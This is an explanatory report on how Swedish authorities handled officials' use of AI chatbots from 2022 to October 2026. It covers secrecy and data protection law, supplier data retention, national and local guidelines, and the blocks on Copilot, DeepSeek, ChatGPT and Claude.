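# The Swedish debate over public officials' use of AI chatbots, 2022 to October 2026

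## What happens when an official types work into a chatbot, and what Swedish law says

Swedish ministers and civil servants began using AI chatbots for official work soon after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These chatbots respond to written requests, such as to summarise a letter, draft a reply or translate a report. Officials often used private or free accounts, under the supplier's standard terms and without an agreement between the supplier and their employer. Public bodies began publishing advice on the practice in 2023. In August 2025, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson drew criticism for using chatbots himself. On 26 October 2026, the Government Offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude, a chatbot from the American company Anthropic, on work computers. Much of the debate concerns what happens to a text after an official sends it to a chatbot, and whether the official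 had the right to send it.

The Government Offices (Regeringskansliet) are a single authority made up of the Prime Minister's Office, the ministries and their shared administration. Most state work happens outside them, in several hundred agencies such as the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency. The government as a whole steers these agencies through ordinances, budgets and formal assignments. An individual minister has no general power to give an agency orders, and the constitution bars the government from deciding how an agency rules on a particular citizen's case. Each agency's management is responsible for its operations, including its computer systems. The government could set common rules on chatbots by ordinance, but ordinarily each agency assesses its own tools and sets its own rules. A block at the Government Offices therefore does not apply at the Tax Agency. Municipalities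 and regions, which run schools, social services and hospitals, are self-governing and also make their own decisions.

### A citizen's letter in a free account

In a hypothetical example, a case officer at a state agency receives a long, signed letter from a citizen explaining that depression made her miss a deadline. The officer opens a free ChatGPT account registered to a private email address, pastes in the whole letter and asks for a summary.

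The text travels over an encrypted connection to OpenAI's servers. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading it on the way, but the model can only summarise readable text, so OpenAI can read it too. OpenAI stores the content on its own systems and those of its service providers, "in the US and around the world". Under its *Europe privacy policy* (version of 24 August 2026), the company also logs the officer's IP address, device and times of use. For users in Europe, OpenAI handles the letter for its own purposes, because its Irish subsidiary is the controller, the party that under data protection law decides why and how personal data is used.

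The chat then stays in the officer's history until the officer deletes it. OpenAI removes it within 30 days of that, unless it needs the chat longer for security or legal reasons or has already stripped it of identifying details and separated it from the account. OpenAI automatically deletes a "temporary chat" within 30 days, with similar exceptions.

A limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors can also read what the official types, for four purposes: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve OpenAI's models if the user has not opted out. OpenAI logs each access. It also asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", a description that fits the citizen's letter.

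By default, OpenAI may also train its models on chats from personal accounts, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The officer can switch this off, but only for new conversations. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, but does not promise to remove all of it. If a free account shows personalised ads and the user has agreed to them, OpenAI uses past chats to select the ads but does not share the chats with advertisers.

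The letter would follow much the same path through a free Claude account. Under the Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, personal data goes to servers in the United States or other countries outside the European Economic Area. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it, but it keeps some chats longer. Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user allows training on them. It keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag a breach of its usage policy, and for five years if the user has clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

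Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes training on user data as something the user chooses to allow, while its privacy policy describes it as something the user must opt out of. Both descriptions go back to a change in *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), which required existing users to make a choice by 8 October that year if they wanted to keep using Claude. An officer who clicked past the question without reading it may have allowed training. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses.

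### The same letter through a business account or an internal platform

If the agency has instead bought a business account, the supplier becomes a processor, which handles personal data on the customer's instructions under a data processing agreement. Anthropic describes its role in Claude for Work this way and does not train on customers' data unless they join a special partner programme. OpenAI does not train on business data by default either. The agency's administrators can read what staff have written, which they cannot do with a private account. But the letter still leaves the agency, and the supplier can keep it.

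With an internal AI platform, the officer types into a window that the employer runs. The employer's server can remove names, keep a log and direct each request to a particular model. If the model runs on the employer's own machines, no outside supplier receives the letter. Many platforms instead send the text to a supplier through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The supplier's terms then matter again.

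The default periods vary by product. Those in the table come from OpenAI's description of its business plans, ConductAtlas's copy of OpenAI's clause on API data, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

| Service | How long the supplier keeps the text |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Until the user deletes it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes it, or a limit of 90 days or more that the customer sets |
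| Claude for Work | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days in back-end storage |
| OpenAI's API | 30 days; customers may request zero retention |
| Anthropic's API | 30 days, or another period by agreement |

Anthropic may keep an exchange flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years, even when the customer is an organisation.

Zero retention is attractive to a public authority because little remains for anyone to read, steal or demand later. Anthropic has not offered it for its most capable models since 9 June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (Anthropic, 2026) requires 30 days' retention for what the company calls Mythos-class models, on every platform that offers them, so that the company can look for patterns of misuse across many requests. The retained text stays with Amazon if the customer uses Amazon Bedrock and with Google if the customer uses Google's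 cloud platform. Anthropic's staff cannot read it by default, and a small group of reviewers can do so only through a controlled procedure that leaves a permanent log. An authority whose platform depends on zero retention has to accept 30-day retention or use a weaker model.

### When sending text to a supplier counts as disclosure

Secrecy in Swedish law is a ban on disclosure that binds both the authority and the individual official, and breaking it can be a crime. The Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act protects some information only if disclosure would cause harm. More sensitive information is secret unless the authority can establish that disclosure would be harmless. Absolute secrecy, which covers most information in tax cases, allows disclosure only under an express exception. How strongly the law protects the citizen's letter therefore depends on which agency holds it and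 what the case concerns.

In its bill to parliament of March 2023, *Sekretessgenombrott vid utlämnande för teknisk bearbetning eller teknisk lagring av uppgifter* (2023), the government said that secret information counts as disclosed once an authority makes it available to a supplier. This applies even if no one at OpenAI ever looks at the letter. The government recognised one exception, for encrypted text that the recipient lacks the technical capacity to decrypt. That exception can cover a company that stores encrypted files, but not a chatbot, which has to read the text to answer. Bills do not bind Swedish courts, but courts give them considerable weight when they interpret a statute.

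The strict view caused problems well before chatbots, because an authority that wanted a company to run its e-mail could not know in advance what citizens would write, and a few secret items that it could not separate out might rule out the whole arrangement. The bill therefore proposed a new exception, which parliament adopted. The amending act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i offentlighets- och sekretesslagen (2009:400)* (2023), took effect on 1 July 2023. Secrecy no longer prevents an authority from giving information to a company, or to another authority, whose task is only to process or store it technically on the first authority's behalf. The exception does not apply if the circumstances make the disclosure unsuitable.

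A free account almost certainly fails the first condition, because the agency has given OpenAI no task and OpenAI uses the text for its own purposes. The ordinary secrecy rules would then apply, and the officer would have to show that they allowed sending a named person's account of her depression to a foreign company.

The business account is harder to judge, because the bill contains support both for and against applying the exception to it. The government had registers, e-mail, calendars and document systems in mind, and stated that the exception was not meant for other outsourced services with digital elements. On that reading, a chatbot that drafts an assessment of a case does more than "technical processing". But the government also expected the range of technical processing to change with technology, and accepted that a supplier's staff may sometimes need to see readable text. It kept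 the phrase "technical processing" unchanged, although Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the privacy authority IMY had asked for a clearer definition during the consultation, and the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency had thought the phrase too narrow for their needs.

Even where the exception applies, the authority must judge suitability. The government listed a good many considerations:

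- how sensitive and how extensive the information is
- what the supplier does to protect it, and whether a duty of confidentiality binds the supplier
- contract terms that could take control of the information away from the authority
- subcontractors, the place of storage and the presence of other customers' data
- the general security situation, in Sweden and abroad

It left the judgement to the authority responsible for the information and saw no need for further guidance. Two agencies can therefore examine the same chatbot and lawfully reach different conclusions. The Police Authority opposed the proposal outright, as did the Prosecution Authority, which wanted authorities to improve their information security first.

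A companion statute, *Lag om tystnadsplikt vid utkontraktering av teknisk bearbetning eller lagring av uppgifter* (Svensk författningssamling, 2020), governs confidentiality at companies that an authority has engaged only for technical processing or storage. It applies only when the authority has engaged the company, so it does not protect citizens when an official uses a free chatbot account.

### Personal data: IMY's guidance

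Authorities must comply with both the secrecy rules and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) explained how it applies the GDPR to chatbots in *GDPR vid användning av generativ AI* (2025), a report commissioned by the government. IMY generally holds that public bodies can use generative AI in compliance with the GDPR if they prepare properly.

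Typing personal data into a free chatbot account is processing under the GDPR, and the employer can become the controller even if the officer acted on his or her own initiative. Since the employer has no data processing agreement with the supplier, the use may breach the regulation. IMY advises employers to make clear that staff may not use such services at work without prior approval and an adequate agreement.

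Even with an agreement, a supplier is a processor only if it has no purpose of its own for the data, and developing its model further would be such a purpose. IMY also points out that large suppliers tend to offer standard contracts with little or no room for negotiation. An authority offered such a contract must decide whether it can comply with the law on those terms, and do without the service if it cannot.

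The authority also needs a legal basis, which for public bodies is normally a task in the public interest. IMY accepts that improving efficiency can make the processing necessary for that task. The requirements are stricter when the risk is higher. An official who summarises a published report that names its authors need not analyse the legal basis further, but processing large volumes of sensitive data may require specific legislation. Health data, such as the citizen's account of her depression, always requires separate legal support.

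IMY had applied this scale to a municipality that wanted AI to help it answer requests for public documents. It examined a narrow service that would mask protected details and a broad one that would handle much more of the work. The legal support was essentially the same for both, but the broad service posed a greater risk to individuals. IMY found strong reasons to consider the narrow service lawful, while the reasons against the broad one outweighed those in favor. For case officers, this suggests that a tool approved for one task is not necessarily approved for others.

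The officer should also put no more personal data into the prompt than the task needs. Removing the citizen's name would help, though the events in the letter might still identify her. If the officer then asked the chatbot how to decide the case, and in practice let the answer determine the decision, the decision could count as automated even if the officer signed it. The GDPR prohibits such decisions, with exceptions.

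Transfers of personal data outside the EU and the European Economic Area need their own legal ground under the GDPR. For the United States, IMY refers to the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, which permits transfers to American companies that have joined it. OpenAI relies on EU decisions that recognise a country's data protection as adequate and, for other countries, on standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission. Even when the GDPR permits a transfer, secrecy rules may still forbid the disclosure.

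### Classified matters

The Security Protection Act of 2018 would rarely apply to the citizen's letter, but it would apply to a ministry's memorandum on air defence. The act covers information whose disclosure could damage Sweden's security, which authorities sort into four classes, from restricted to top secret. Before an outside company may gain access to such information, the authority may have to carry out a special security assessment, test whether the arrangement is suitable and consult a supervisory authority. The government said in 2023 that these requirements apply in addition to the new secrecy exception. An official who pastes classified text into a consumer chatbot has skipped this procedure, and the chatbot's privacy settings do not replace it.

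### Prompts and answers as official documents

The public access principle gives anyone the right to read official documents that secrecy does not cover. A document is official if an authority holds it and has either received it from outside or drawn it up itself. The citizen's letter became an official document on the day it arrived, although secrecy may well cover the health details.

The Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution, has no special rule for prompts. Under the ordinary rules, a working note or a draft usually stays outside the public record unless the authority archives it, sends it out or uses it to add facts to a case. Most prompts asking for a summary would probably count as notes. A chatbot's answer becomes an official document if the officer places it in the case file or sends it to the citizen.

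If an official uses a free account, one could argue that they have sent a text to an outside company and received another in return, which would make both texts official documents. The Freedom of the Press Act exempts material that comes back from purely technical processing, and the government gave that phrase the same meaning in the secrecy rule of 2023. Doubt about whether a chatbot performs "only" technical processing therefore also affects public access.

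IMY has addressed a related question, the right of individuals under the GDPR to see data about themselves. It considers that a prompt may be exempt as an unfinished text or a note, as long as the authority has not passed it to a third party. A processor does not count as a third party, but a supplier that acts as controller, as OpenAI does for consumer accounts, presumably does. The officer who used the free account may therefore have lost the exemption for the agency. The agency also cannot search the officer's personal account if someone asks to see the chat.

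### Disclosure, training and foreign access

The phrase "the data ends up with the Americans" covers at least three dangers that need different remedies, though participants in the debate often treat them as one.

If secrecy rules barred the officer from giving the letter to OpenAI, the unlawful disclosure is complete as soon as the text becomes available to the company, whether or not anyone reads it. Switching off training or deleting the chat a minute later does not undo it. An authority can prevent it by making a lawful arrangement beforehand or by running a model on its own machines.

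The chatbot's provider may later use the text to train its models. A model can retain personal data from its training material, and IMY warns that a user may extract it by accident or an attacker on purpose. The chance that one letter among an enormous number of chats will resurface in recognisable form is probably small, but training is hard to reverse. Anthropic, for example, does not remove a user's data from models it has already trained. This is the easiest of the dangers to avoid, since business terms exclude training by default and even free accounts have a setting to turn it off.

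A foreign state's access to the stored text depends mainly on which company controls it and which country's law binds that company. OpenAI may give personal data to government authorities to comply with a legal obligation, and in several other situations, such as to protect its own rights or public safety. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with a valid legal order demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. IMY's *DSO-konferensen 10 december 2024* (2024) explains to data protection officers that, under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to hand over personal data has force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance, though other grounds for a transfer may exist. A company subject to both laws may therefore be unable to comply with both.

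A business account only partly reduces this exposure, by shortening the time the supplier holds the text and giving the customer more control over it. During the consultation on the 2023 secrecy rule, the Swedish Security Service wanted authorities to consider whether a supplier is subject to another country's legal system. The companies' terms show that a legal route to the text exists, but they are not evidence that any state has used it to read a Swedish official's chats.

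## 2023 to early 2025: the first advice to public employees

eSam, a body through which Swedish authorities cooperate on digital matters, published *Råd vid intern kommunikation om användning av AI-baserade chattbotar* (2023), or "Advice on internal communication about the use of AI-based chatbots", on 17 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The four-page memo was a non-binding aid for public employers, with suggested wording that they could send to their staff. eSam condensed it from messages about chatbots that several of its members had already sent to their employees.

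eSam started from the view that an employee who types something into a chatbot discloses it. Staff should therefore leave out personal data and anything under secrecy. They should also leave out passwords, source code and all other internal information, by which eSam meant whatever would be unsuitable for the authority's public website.

This website test goes further than the secrecy rules. A draft budget may contain nothing secret, but an authority would be unlikely to publish it, so under the test it should not go into a chatbot. Employees can also apply the test without knowing the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act. eSam did not think the test caught everything, because words that look harmless individually could together reveal an authority's coming plans, strategies and decisions. For that risk, eSam could only ask employees to judge overall whether a text was suitable to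 type in.

Within these limits, eSam encouraged staff to try the technology. They could ask very open questions that no one could link to the authority, and use the answers to supplement their own work. They had to check facts and sources, and they were as responsible for the result as if they had written it themselves. eSam also wanted them to be open about when and how they had used a chatbot, and to tell their manager about errors or misuse.

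The memo does not list acceptable chatbots or say whether staff should use private accounts or whether employers should block the services. Each authority had to decide these matters itself. Mid Sweden University's *ChatGPT* (2023) records that the university, a state agency, approved the service on 2 June 2023, provided that staff entered no sensitive material and no personal data beyond what the login required.

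Ireland was more cautious that summer. After its National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance on 1 June 2023, one government department restricted access to AI tools by default until it had worked out how to assess the risks. Its minister told the Irish parliament in October that the department was not using chatbots for any of its functions (Oireachtas, 2023).

### Digg puts questions to ChatGPT

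Digg, the Swedish Agency for Digital Government, had meanwhile examined the quality of ChatGPT's answers. In *Vem är det som svarar?* ("Who is answering?"), a paper dated 16 March 2023, Skargren, García Ambrosiani, Norlin-Schönfeldt and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the role of an analyst at the agency, which monitors Sweden's digitalisation. They asked about digital change in society, people whom digital services leave behind and Sweden's main challenges. The questions became harder, from defining a term to proposing new solutions and accounting for sources. The agency ran the test in December 2022 and again in February 2023, when it added follow-up questions.

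Digg's analysts judged the answers on two scales from educational research. Bloom's revised taxonomy separates kinds of knowledge, such as facts, concepts and methods, and ranks what a person can do with that knowledge, from remembering to creating. The SOLO taxonomy has five levels. An answer at the first level misses the question, one at the second covers a single aspect of it, and one at the third covers several aspects separately. An answer at the fourth level joins the aspects into a whole, and one at the fifth also applies the reasoning to unfamiliar areas.

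Most of ChatGPT's answers reached the second-lowest SOLO level, with some signs of the third. They had improved only marginally by February. That month ChatGPT first described "digital structural transformation" as a change in society and the economy, then, after a follow-up question, as a change in an organisation or industry. It listed broadband and digital skills among Sweden's particular challenges, although Sweden does well on both in international comparisons. It could not give sources for any of its answers. Skargren and colleagues still thought it fantastic that a machine could answer coherently and fairly sensibly in such a complex field, but they worried that the confident wording would mislead readers who did not already know the subject.

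The experiment was a rough measurement. Digg's analysts wrote the questions and graded the answers themselves, and they had no human answers to compare with. They had not tried GPT-4, a much improved model that OpenAI released two days before the paper came out, so the grades were soon out of date. The experiment also tested only the quality of the answers. General questions about digitalisation contain nothing that an authority needs to protect, and data collection appeared only among the topics for further discussion at the end of the paper.

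### The national guidelines of January 2025

More than a year passed before the government asked for national advice. On 4 July 2024, it commissioned Digg and the privacy authority IMY to write guidelines on generative AI, which produces text, images or code (*Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten att ta fram riktlinjer*). It also told Digg to promote the use of AI in public administration through training. The two agencies published the guidelines on Digg's website in January 2025. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish organisation for copyright holders, lists 18 guidelines in seven areas in its summary, *Guidelines for generative AI for government agencies*: management and responsibility, information security, copyright, data protection, ethics, labour law and procurement.

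Digg's *Riktlinjer för användning av generativ AI och kompetenshöjande insatser* (2025), the agencies' report on the work, summarizes the advice to public bodies, which is to use generative AI where it makes their work faster or better, while keeping in mind the law, the risks and their own responsibility, especially when they handle sensitive data. A recurring recommendation is that every public body should have an AI policy.

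IMY wrote the part on data protection, which deals directly with consumer chatbots. IMY advised employers to require prior approval and a data processing agreement, and to procure the service for the use they had in mind. It also advised them to decide whether everyone needed the service or only some units, and to write down what information staff may enter. IMY warned that an AI assistant built into ordinary office software may bring up documents the user should never have been able to open if the employer has been careless with access rights.

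IMY was stricter than eSam had been. In 2023 eSam let employees use their own judgement in putting open questions to a freely available chatbot. Under IMY's advice as worded, the employer should first approve the service and have an agreement with the supplier, with no exception for open questions.

The guidelines are not legally binding themselves. Mats Snäll, who led the work at Digg, told state employers at a webinar in February 2025 that the guidelines did not prescribe what to do, "only how you can think", according to Arbetsgivarverket (2025), the Swedish Agency for Government Employers. The laws on which the guidelines are based are binding, however, and because IMY supervises compliance with the GDPR, an authority that ignores IMY's interpretation of the regulation takes a risk.

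More than 300 people from across the state administration had signed up for the webinar, and Snäll spent much of it encouraging employers to start using AI. He advised them to begin with something they needed that did not involve sensitive information, and urged them to set limits but also to enjoy discovering the technology. He mentioned translation and masking documents as tasks that any agency could benefit from. Masking fits poorly with his advice about sensitive information, because the tool has to process the details that the authority wants to hide.

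Digg called the guidelines a first version and considered it impossible to write complete and lasting ones in the time available. It had assumed that the use of generative AI in public administration was still fairly low, and expected the guidelines to help mainly organisations that had not started using it or had only just started. Organisations that already used AI might find them insufficient.

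### Nacka: the employee decides what is open

Nacka, a municipality just east of Stockholm, set out its local policy in *Så här gör vi i Nacka AI* (2025). The policy, last updated on 3 March 2025, covers every employee and elected politician in the municipality and its companies. The first point on its list of things to remember is that "you are responsible for the information you enter into an AI service". In publicly available services such as ChatGPT, people may enter only open information, meaning information that anyone could put on a web page or in social media.

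For example, an administrator at a Nacka school may paste the municipality's published school plan into ChatGPT and ask for a summary, but not a parent's e-mail about a child's diagnosis. Even with the names removed, the rest of the e-mail is still not open information. She should also keep out an unpublished draft plan for merging two classes, even if it contains no personal data and nothing secret.

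A Nacka employee who often needs help with such texts can send a request to the group that prepares the municipality's digital projects. A service that the municipality has procured and assessed may process even secret information, as long as the municipality has a legal basis and the service meets its security requirements.

The administrator must classify each text correctly when she uses it, which Nacka kommun acknowledges can be hard. Pieces of information that are not secret separately may become secret when combined, and people with a statutory duty of confidentiality must be particularly careful about when they use AI. Nacka requires its staff to take security courses and report mistakes. Its rules do not provide for a filter or log that would show what someone had typed into a public service.

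Making the employee responsible does not relieve the municipality of its own responsibility, since it can still be the controller under the GDPR. The municipality mainly gains a rule it can cite after a mistake.

Nacka also departed from the earlier advice by not generally requiring people to disclose that they have used AI, which eSam had wanted. It also lets staff use public services without a data processing agreement as long as the information is open, which is hard to reconcile with IMY's wording. Nacka could reasonably reply that, for most prompts, an agreement matters little if the prompt contains no personal data, but IMY points out that an answer may contain personal data the model learned in training.

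### How many agencies had rules

Akavia, a union for university graduates, surveyed the 30 largest state agencies between 26 November and 12 December 2024, shortly before the national guidelines came out. It measured size by full-time equivalent staff and left out universities and county administrative boards. Of the 23 agencies that answered, 13 used AI in their work, two were running pilot projects and eight planned to use it, reports Birath (2024), in *Är myndigheterna rustade för AI-transformationen?* ("Are the agencies equipped for the AI transformation?"). Fewer had prepared for it:

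| | Yes | No | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy or similar document | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Policy or guidelines on how staff may use AI | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Relevant training offered to staff | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Some agencies skipped some of the questions. Several of the agencies that had offered training had given it only to certain groups, often managers.

More than a year and a half after eSam's memo, 11 of 23 large agencies reported having guidelines for their staff. The survey did not cover small agencies, which have fewer lawyers and security specialists to write such rules, so the share among all agencies may well have been lower. Six agencies did not reply, among them the Armed Forces and the Public Employment Service, and the Police Authority declined without giving a reason. Birath found it remarkable that several of the largest agencies would not answer general questions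 about their use of AI, and cautioned against drawing far-reaching conclusions about the state as a whole.

The survey also does not measure how common consumer chatbots were in state offices. Its questions counted image recognition and forecasting as AI, so the 13 agencies were not necessarily using chatbots. Akavia surveyed employers rather than employees, and an agency has little way of knowing how many of its case officers have a ChatGPT account on their own phone.

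### The Government Offices and the missing cases

The Government Offices were among the 23 that answered, but Birath gives only totals, which don't show whether they were one of the 11 with guidelines. No chatbot policy of theirs from 2023 or 2024 appears to be public. They could have had one on their intranet, since they didn't have to publish it. It is therefore unclear what the government's own staff could do with ChatGPT in those years, though the advice the government commissioned for everyone else is well documented.

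There also seems to be no publicly known case from this period of a Swedish official being criticized for using ChatGPT at work. Mistakes may have been rare, or they may have been common but undiscovered, since a chat in a private account leaves no trace in the employer's systems and text sent to OpenAI's servers usually causes no visible harm. The lack of known cases is therefore little evidence that the advice worked.

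### Advice instead of a block

The Swedish advice relied on employees to judge for themselves what they could type into a chatbot, and left access open unless an employer closed it. Some employers did. For example, the city of Gothenburg's IT department decided to close an AI chat service temporarily, according to the city's document *Microsoft Copilot*.

There was a good case for this approach in 2023. Much of what an official might want from a chatbot, such as an explanation of a term or a summary of a published report, involves no protected information. A block on work computers would have stopped that use too, and some employees would probably have turned to their own phones, where their employer could see even less of what they were doing. Agencies also needed some experience with the technology before they could decide what to buy. Denmark's agency for digital government, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen,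 reasoned in a similar way. Its *Guide til offentlige myndigheder om brug af generativ kunstig intelligens* accepted free tools for getting an overview of public information or producing ideas and drafts, but warned that suppliers often have the right to reuse what people type.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which handles payments to more than 20 million people, took the opposite approach. Out of concern for their data, it forbade staff to use public chatbots for its business or on its devices, but allowed AI applications inside its own systems. It later dropped the ban, according to Civil Service World's *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*. The reversal suggests that a large employer may find a general ban hard to maintain, though it does not show that the ban failed to protect data.

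Swedish constitutional practice was another reason to give advice, since each agency is responsible for its own tools. Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, was still defending this arrangement in February 2026. In reply to a question from a member of parliament, he referred to the guidelines from Digg and IMY and stressed the government's great confidence in the agencies (Slottner, 2026).

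The advice asked too much of individual employees. Lawyers and authorities disagreed about whether secrecy allows a disclosure when the government changed the rules in 2023, yet a case officer had to avoid the problem within seconds, often without an approved tool, and a mistake was hard to undo. The website test made the decision easier, but it ruled out the tasks where a chatbot would most help a busy official, such as summarising a long letter from a citizen or drafting the reply. Employees could get far more help with casework by ignoring the advice, at almost no risk of discovery.

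An employer could reduce that temptation by offering an approved tool for the forbidden tasks. IMY's 2025 advice and Nacka's procedure for procured services broadly supported this approach. But procurement, legal review and security assessment took months, and anyone could open a free account in minutes.

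## 2025: Gothenburg closes Copilot and the Government Offices restrict DeepSeek

An employer that closes a chatbot no longer has to trust each employee to judge every text correctly. Gothenburg closed Microsoft's Copilot chat to its staff, most likely in early 2025, even though it had an agreement with Microsoft. The Government Offices restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek before October 2026, possibly after 2025, but the exact date does not appear to be public.

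### Gothenburg closes a chatbot covered by an agreement

Intraservice, the city's IT department, told staff it was temporarily closing Copilot while it investigated how to make such services safer to use. It began shutting the service off in stages on 30 January. The notice has no year, but 2025 fits best because Intraservice gave new functions as one of its reasons, and Microsoft had relaunched its workplace chat with more functions in mid-January 2025. The closure covered every city department and the municipal companies that got Microsoft's office software through Intraservice.

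Staff opened Copilot through the city's Microsoft 365 service or in the Edge browser, and Microsoft's data protection agreement covered what they typed. IMY had just advised public employers to require such an agreement. Intraservice acknowledged the protection but still saw a risk that employees would enter sensitive information and that processing in Microsoft's cloud would expose it. It did not report that this had happened.

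Intraservice also warned that when an employee uses an AI chat while working in a system opened in a browser, information from that system could reach the chat's supplier. Many parts of the city do their work in important systems of this kind. Suppose a social worker has a child's case file open and asks the chat what a medical term means. Depending on the settings, a chat built into a browser can read the page on the screen, so the supplier may receive the file even though she typed only one word. She would still pass eSam's website test, because it concerns what an employee types.

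Intraservice also thought that Microsoft's changes to Copilot had made accidental misuse more likely. With cloud services generally, the supplier can add functions after the customer has assessed the product, and the customer then has to assess it again or rely on an outdated assessment.

Intraservice announced the closure only for Copilot. The drawback was that employees who could still open ChatGPT in the same browser would have lost a chatbot covered by an agreement while keeping access to one that was not. But Copilot was part of the software that staff used all day, which could easily suggest that the city had approved it for all their work. People are probably more likely to paste a real case into a tool like that than into a website they have to look up.

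Intraservice wanted to finish the investigation quickly but could not tell staff when Copilot would return. It is unclear what the investigation concluded, what conditions it set for reopening the service, and whether the city accepted them.

### Two members of parliament ask for a DeepSeek ban

DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 when it presented a model that it said rivalled ChatGPT at much lower cost. Under its privacy policy, the company stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Companies there must comply with the Chinese government's requests for data, a concern described in Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*. In early February, the Australian government concluded that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable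 risk" to national security and ordered federal bodies to remove it from their devices and systems immediately.

The same month, after a warning from Norway's national security authority, the Norwegian parliament banned DeepSeek on all phones, tablets and computers with access to its systems, according to the OECD's *Norwegian parliament bans Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). The Danish parliament advised its members and staff to uninstall the chatbot from their parliament-issued devices.

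On 17 February, Björn Söder, a member of parliament for the Sweden Democrats, asked the defence minister, Pål Jonson, why Sweden had not banned DeepSeek in the state administration, particularly in security-sensitive work. Söder (2025) reports in *Kinesisk AI-tjänst inom svensk statsförvaltning* that the Swedish parliament's administration was following the issue but had no plans to block or ban the service. He thought this questionable given the warnings and wanted Sweden to err on the side of caution. His party colleague Markus Wiechel asked a similar question, and also what else the government would do about the threats from such services.

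The Nordic examples supported only part of what Söder wanted. The Norwegian and Danish parliaments had made rules for their own equipment, and the Swedish parliament could have done the same without involving the government. A ban across the state administration was a much larger step. Insurance Journal reports that the Czech government took that step in July 2025, banning its public administration from using any DeepSeek services.

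### The government leaves the decision to each agency

Gunnar Strömmer, the justice minister, answered both questions on 26 February, in Justitiedepartementet's *Svar på frågorna 2024/25:801 av Björn Söder (SD)* (2025). He argued that parliament could not ban a particular app or service by law, because the constitution requires laws to be general to some degree and bars parliament from making a decision that applies only to one specific case.

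He then referred to the new guidelines from Digg and IMY, and to each agency's responsibility for its own security. Systematic work on information security could include deciding which services and apps staff may use. Organisations whose work affects national security must also carry out a security protection analysis to identify their risks and the protection they need, and make sure their staff have the necessary security training. If such an organisation considered a particular app a risk, it could itself decide to restrict it.

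Even if the constitutional argument rules out a law naming DeepSeek, Parliament could presumably legislate on a category of services, such as those whose suppliers must hand over data to certain foreign states. Strömmer also did not explain why the government could not act by ordinance or formal assignment. His reply seems to reflect a choice to leave the matter to the agencies more than a lack of alternatives.

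That choice had some justification, because a museum faces different risks from an agency that plans air defence, and a list of forbidden products would soon be out of date. But whether a Chinese company may have to give data to the Chinese state doesn't depend on which agency uses its product, and most agencies are poorly placed to investigate the question. The Swedish Security Service or the government could have assessed the company once for all of them.

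### What is known about the restriction

The Government Offices are a separate authority and could make the kind of decision Strömmer described. The evidence that they did comes from foreign reports on the block of ChatGPT and Claude in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), a Ukrainian report that refers to the Swedish public broadcasters, the Government Offices had already blocked DeepSeek. Enikos' *Σουηδία* (2026), a Greek report, lists DeepSeek among the services the Government Offices had not approved. Staff may still be able to open an unapproved service on a work computer, so the two accounts differ in substance.

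Neither report gives a date for the restriction. Strömmer did not mention one in February 2025, which is weak evidence that it came later, but he was asked about the state administration as a whole and had no particular reason to bring up his own workplace.

The grounds are also undocumented. The most natural explanation is that the Government Offices feared Chinese access to the data, as other governments did. They may instead have objected to the use of any AI service without an agreement. According to Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026), their head of digitalisation warned staff in October 2026 that such use could have consequences for information security, a concern that would rule out DeepSeek wherever it kept its servers.

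The Government Offices closed DeepSeek while the American services were still open, which suggests but does not prove that they acted because of China and judged DeepSeek by a separate standard. The other possible reason is the missing agreement, but that applied equally to consumer accounts with ChatGPT and Claude, so in that case the Government Offices were slow to act on it.

The restriction seems to have attracted little public attention. Söder and Wiechel had shown there was some political demand for a ban, and there is no sign of a campaign against one.

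It is hard to tell how many other Swedish authorities restricted DeepSeek, because authorities have no general duty to announce which websites they block and some may prefer not to for security reasons. Dagens PS reports that the Tax Agency and the National Board of Institutional Care, which runs compulsory care for young people and people with addictions, had blocked AI services by October 2026, but it does not mention DeepSeek.

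### What an agreement can and cannot do

The main weakness of a consumer account is that the supplier uses the text for its own purposes. A data processing agreement deals with this fairly well, and the customer can demand correction or compensation if the supplier breaks the terms.

Gothenburg worried about which texts employees sent to Microsoft and what the browser sent with them. The agreement with Microsoft governed the text only after Microsoft received it. A city can reduce the risk by training its staff, preventing the chat from reading open pages, or filtering out personal data before a prompt leaves its network. Closing the service removes the risk from that service entirely, but also ends all its harmless uses.

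Suppose a Swedish agency had persuaded DeepSeek to promise never to give the agency's data to anyone else. If a Chinese authority then demanded the data under Chinese law, DeepSeek would have to break either the contract or the law. It would probably break the contract, and the agency might never find out. Even if the agency did and received compensation, the information would no longer be secret.

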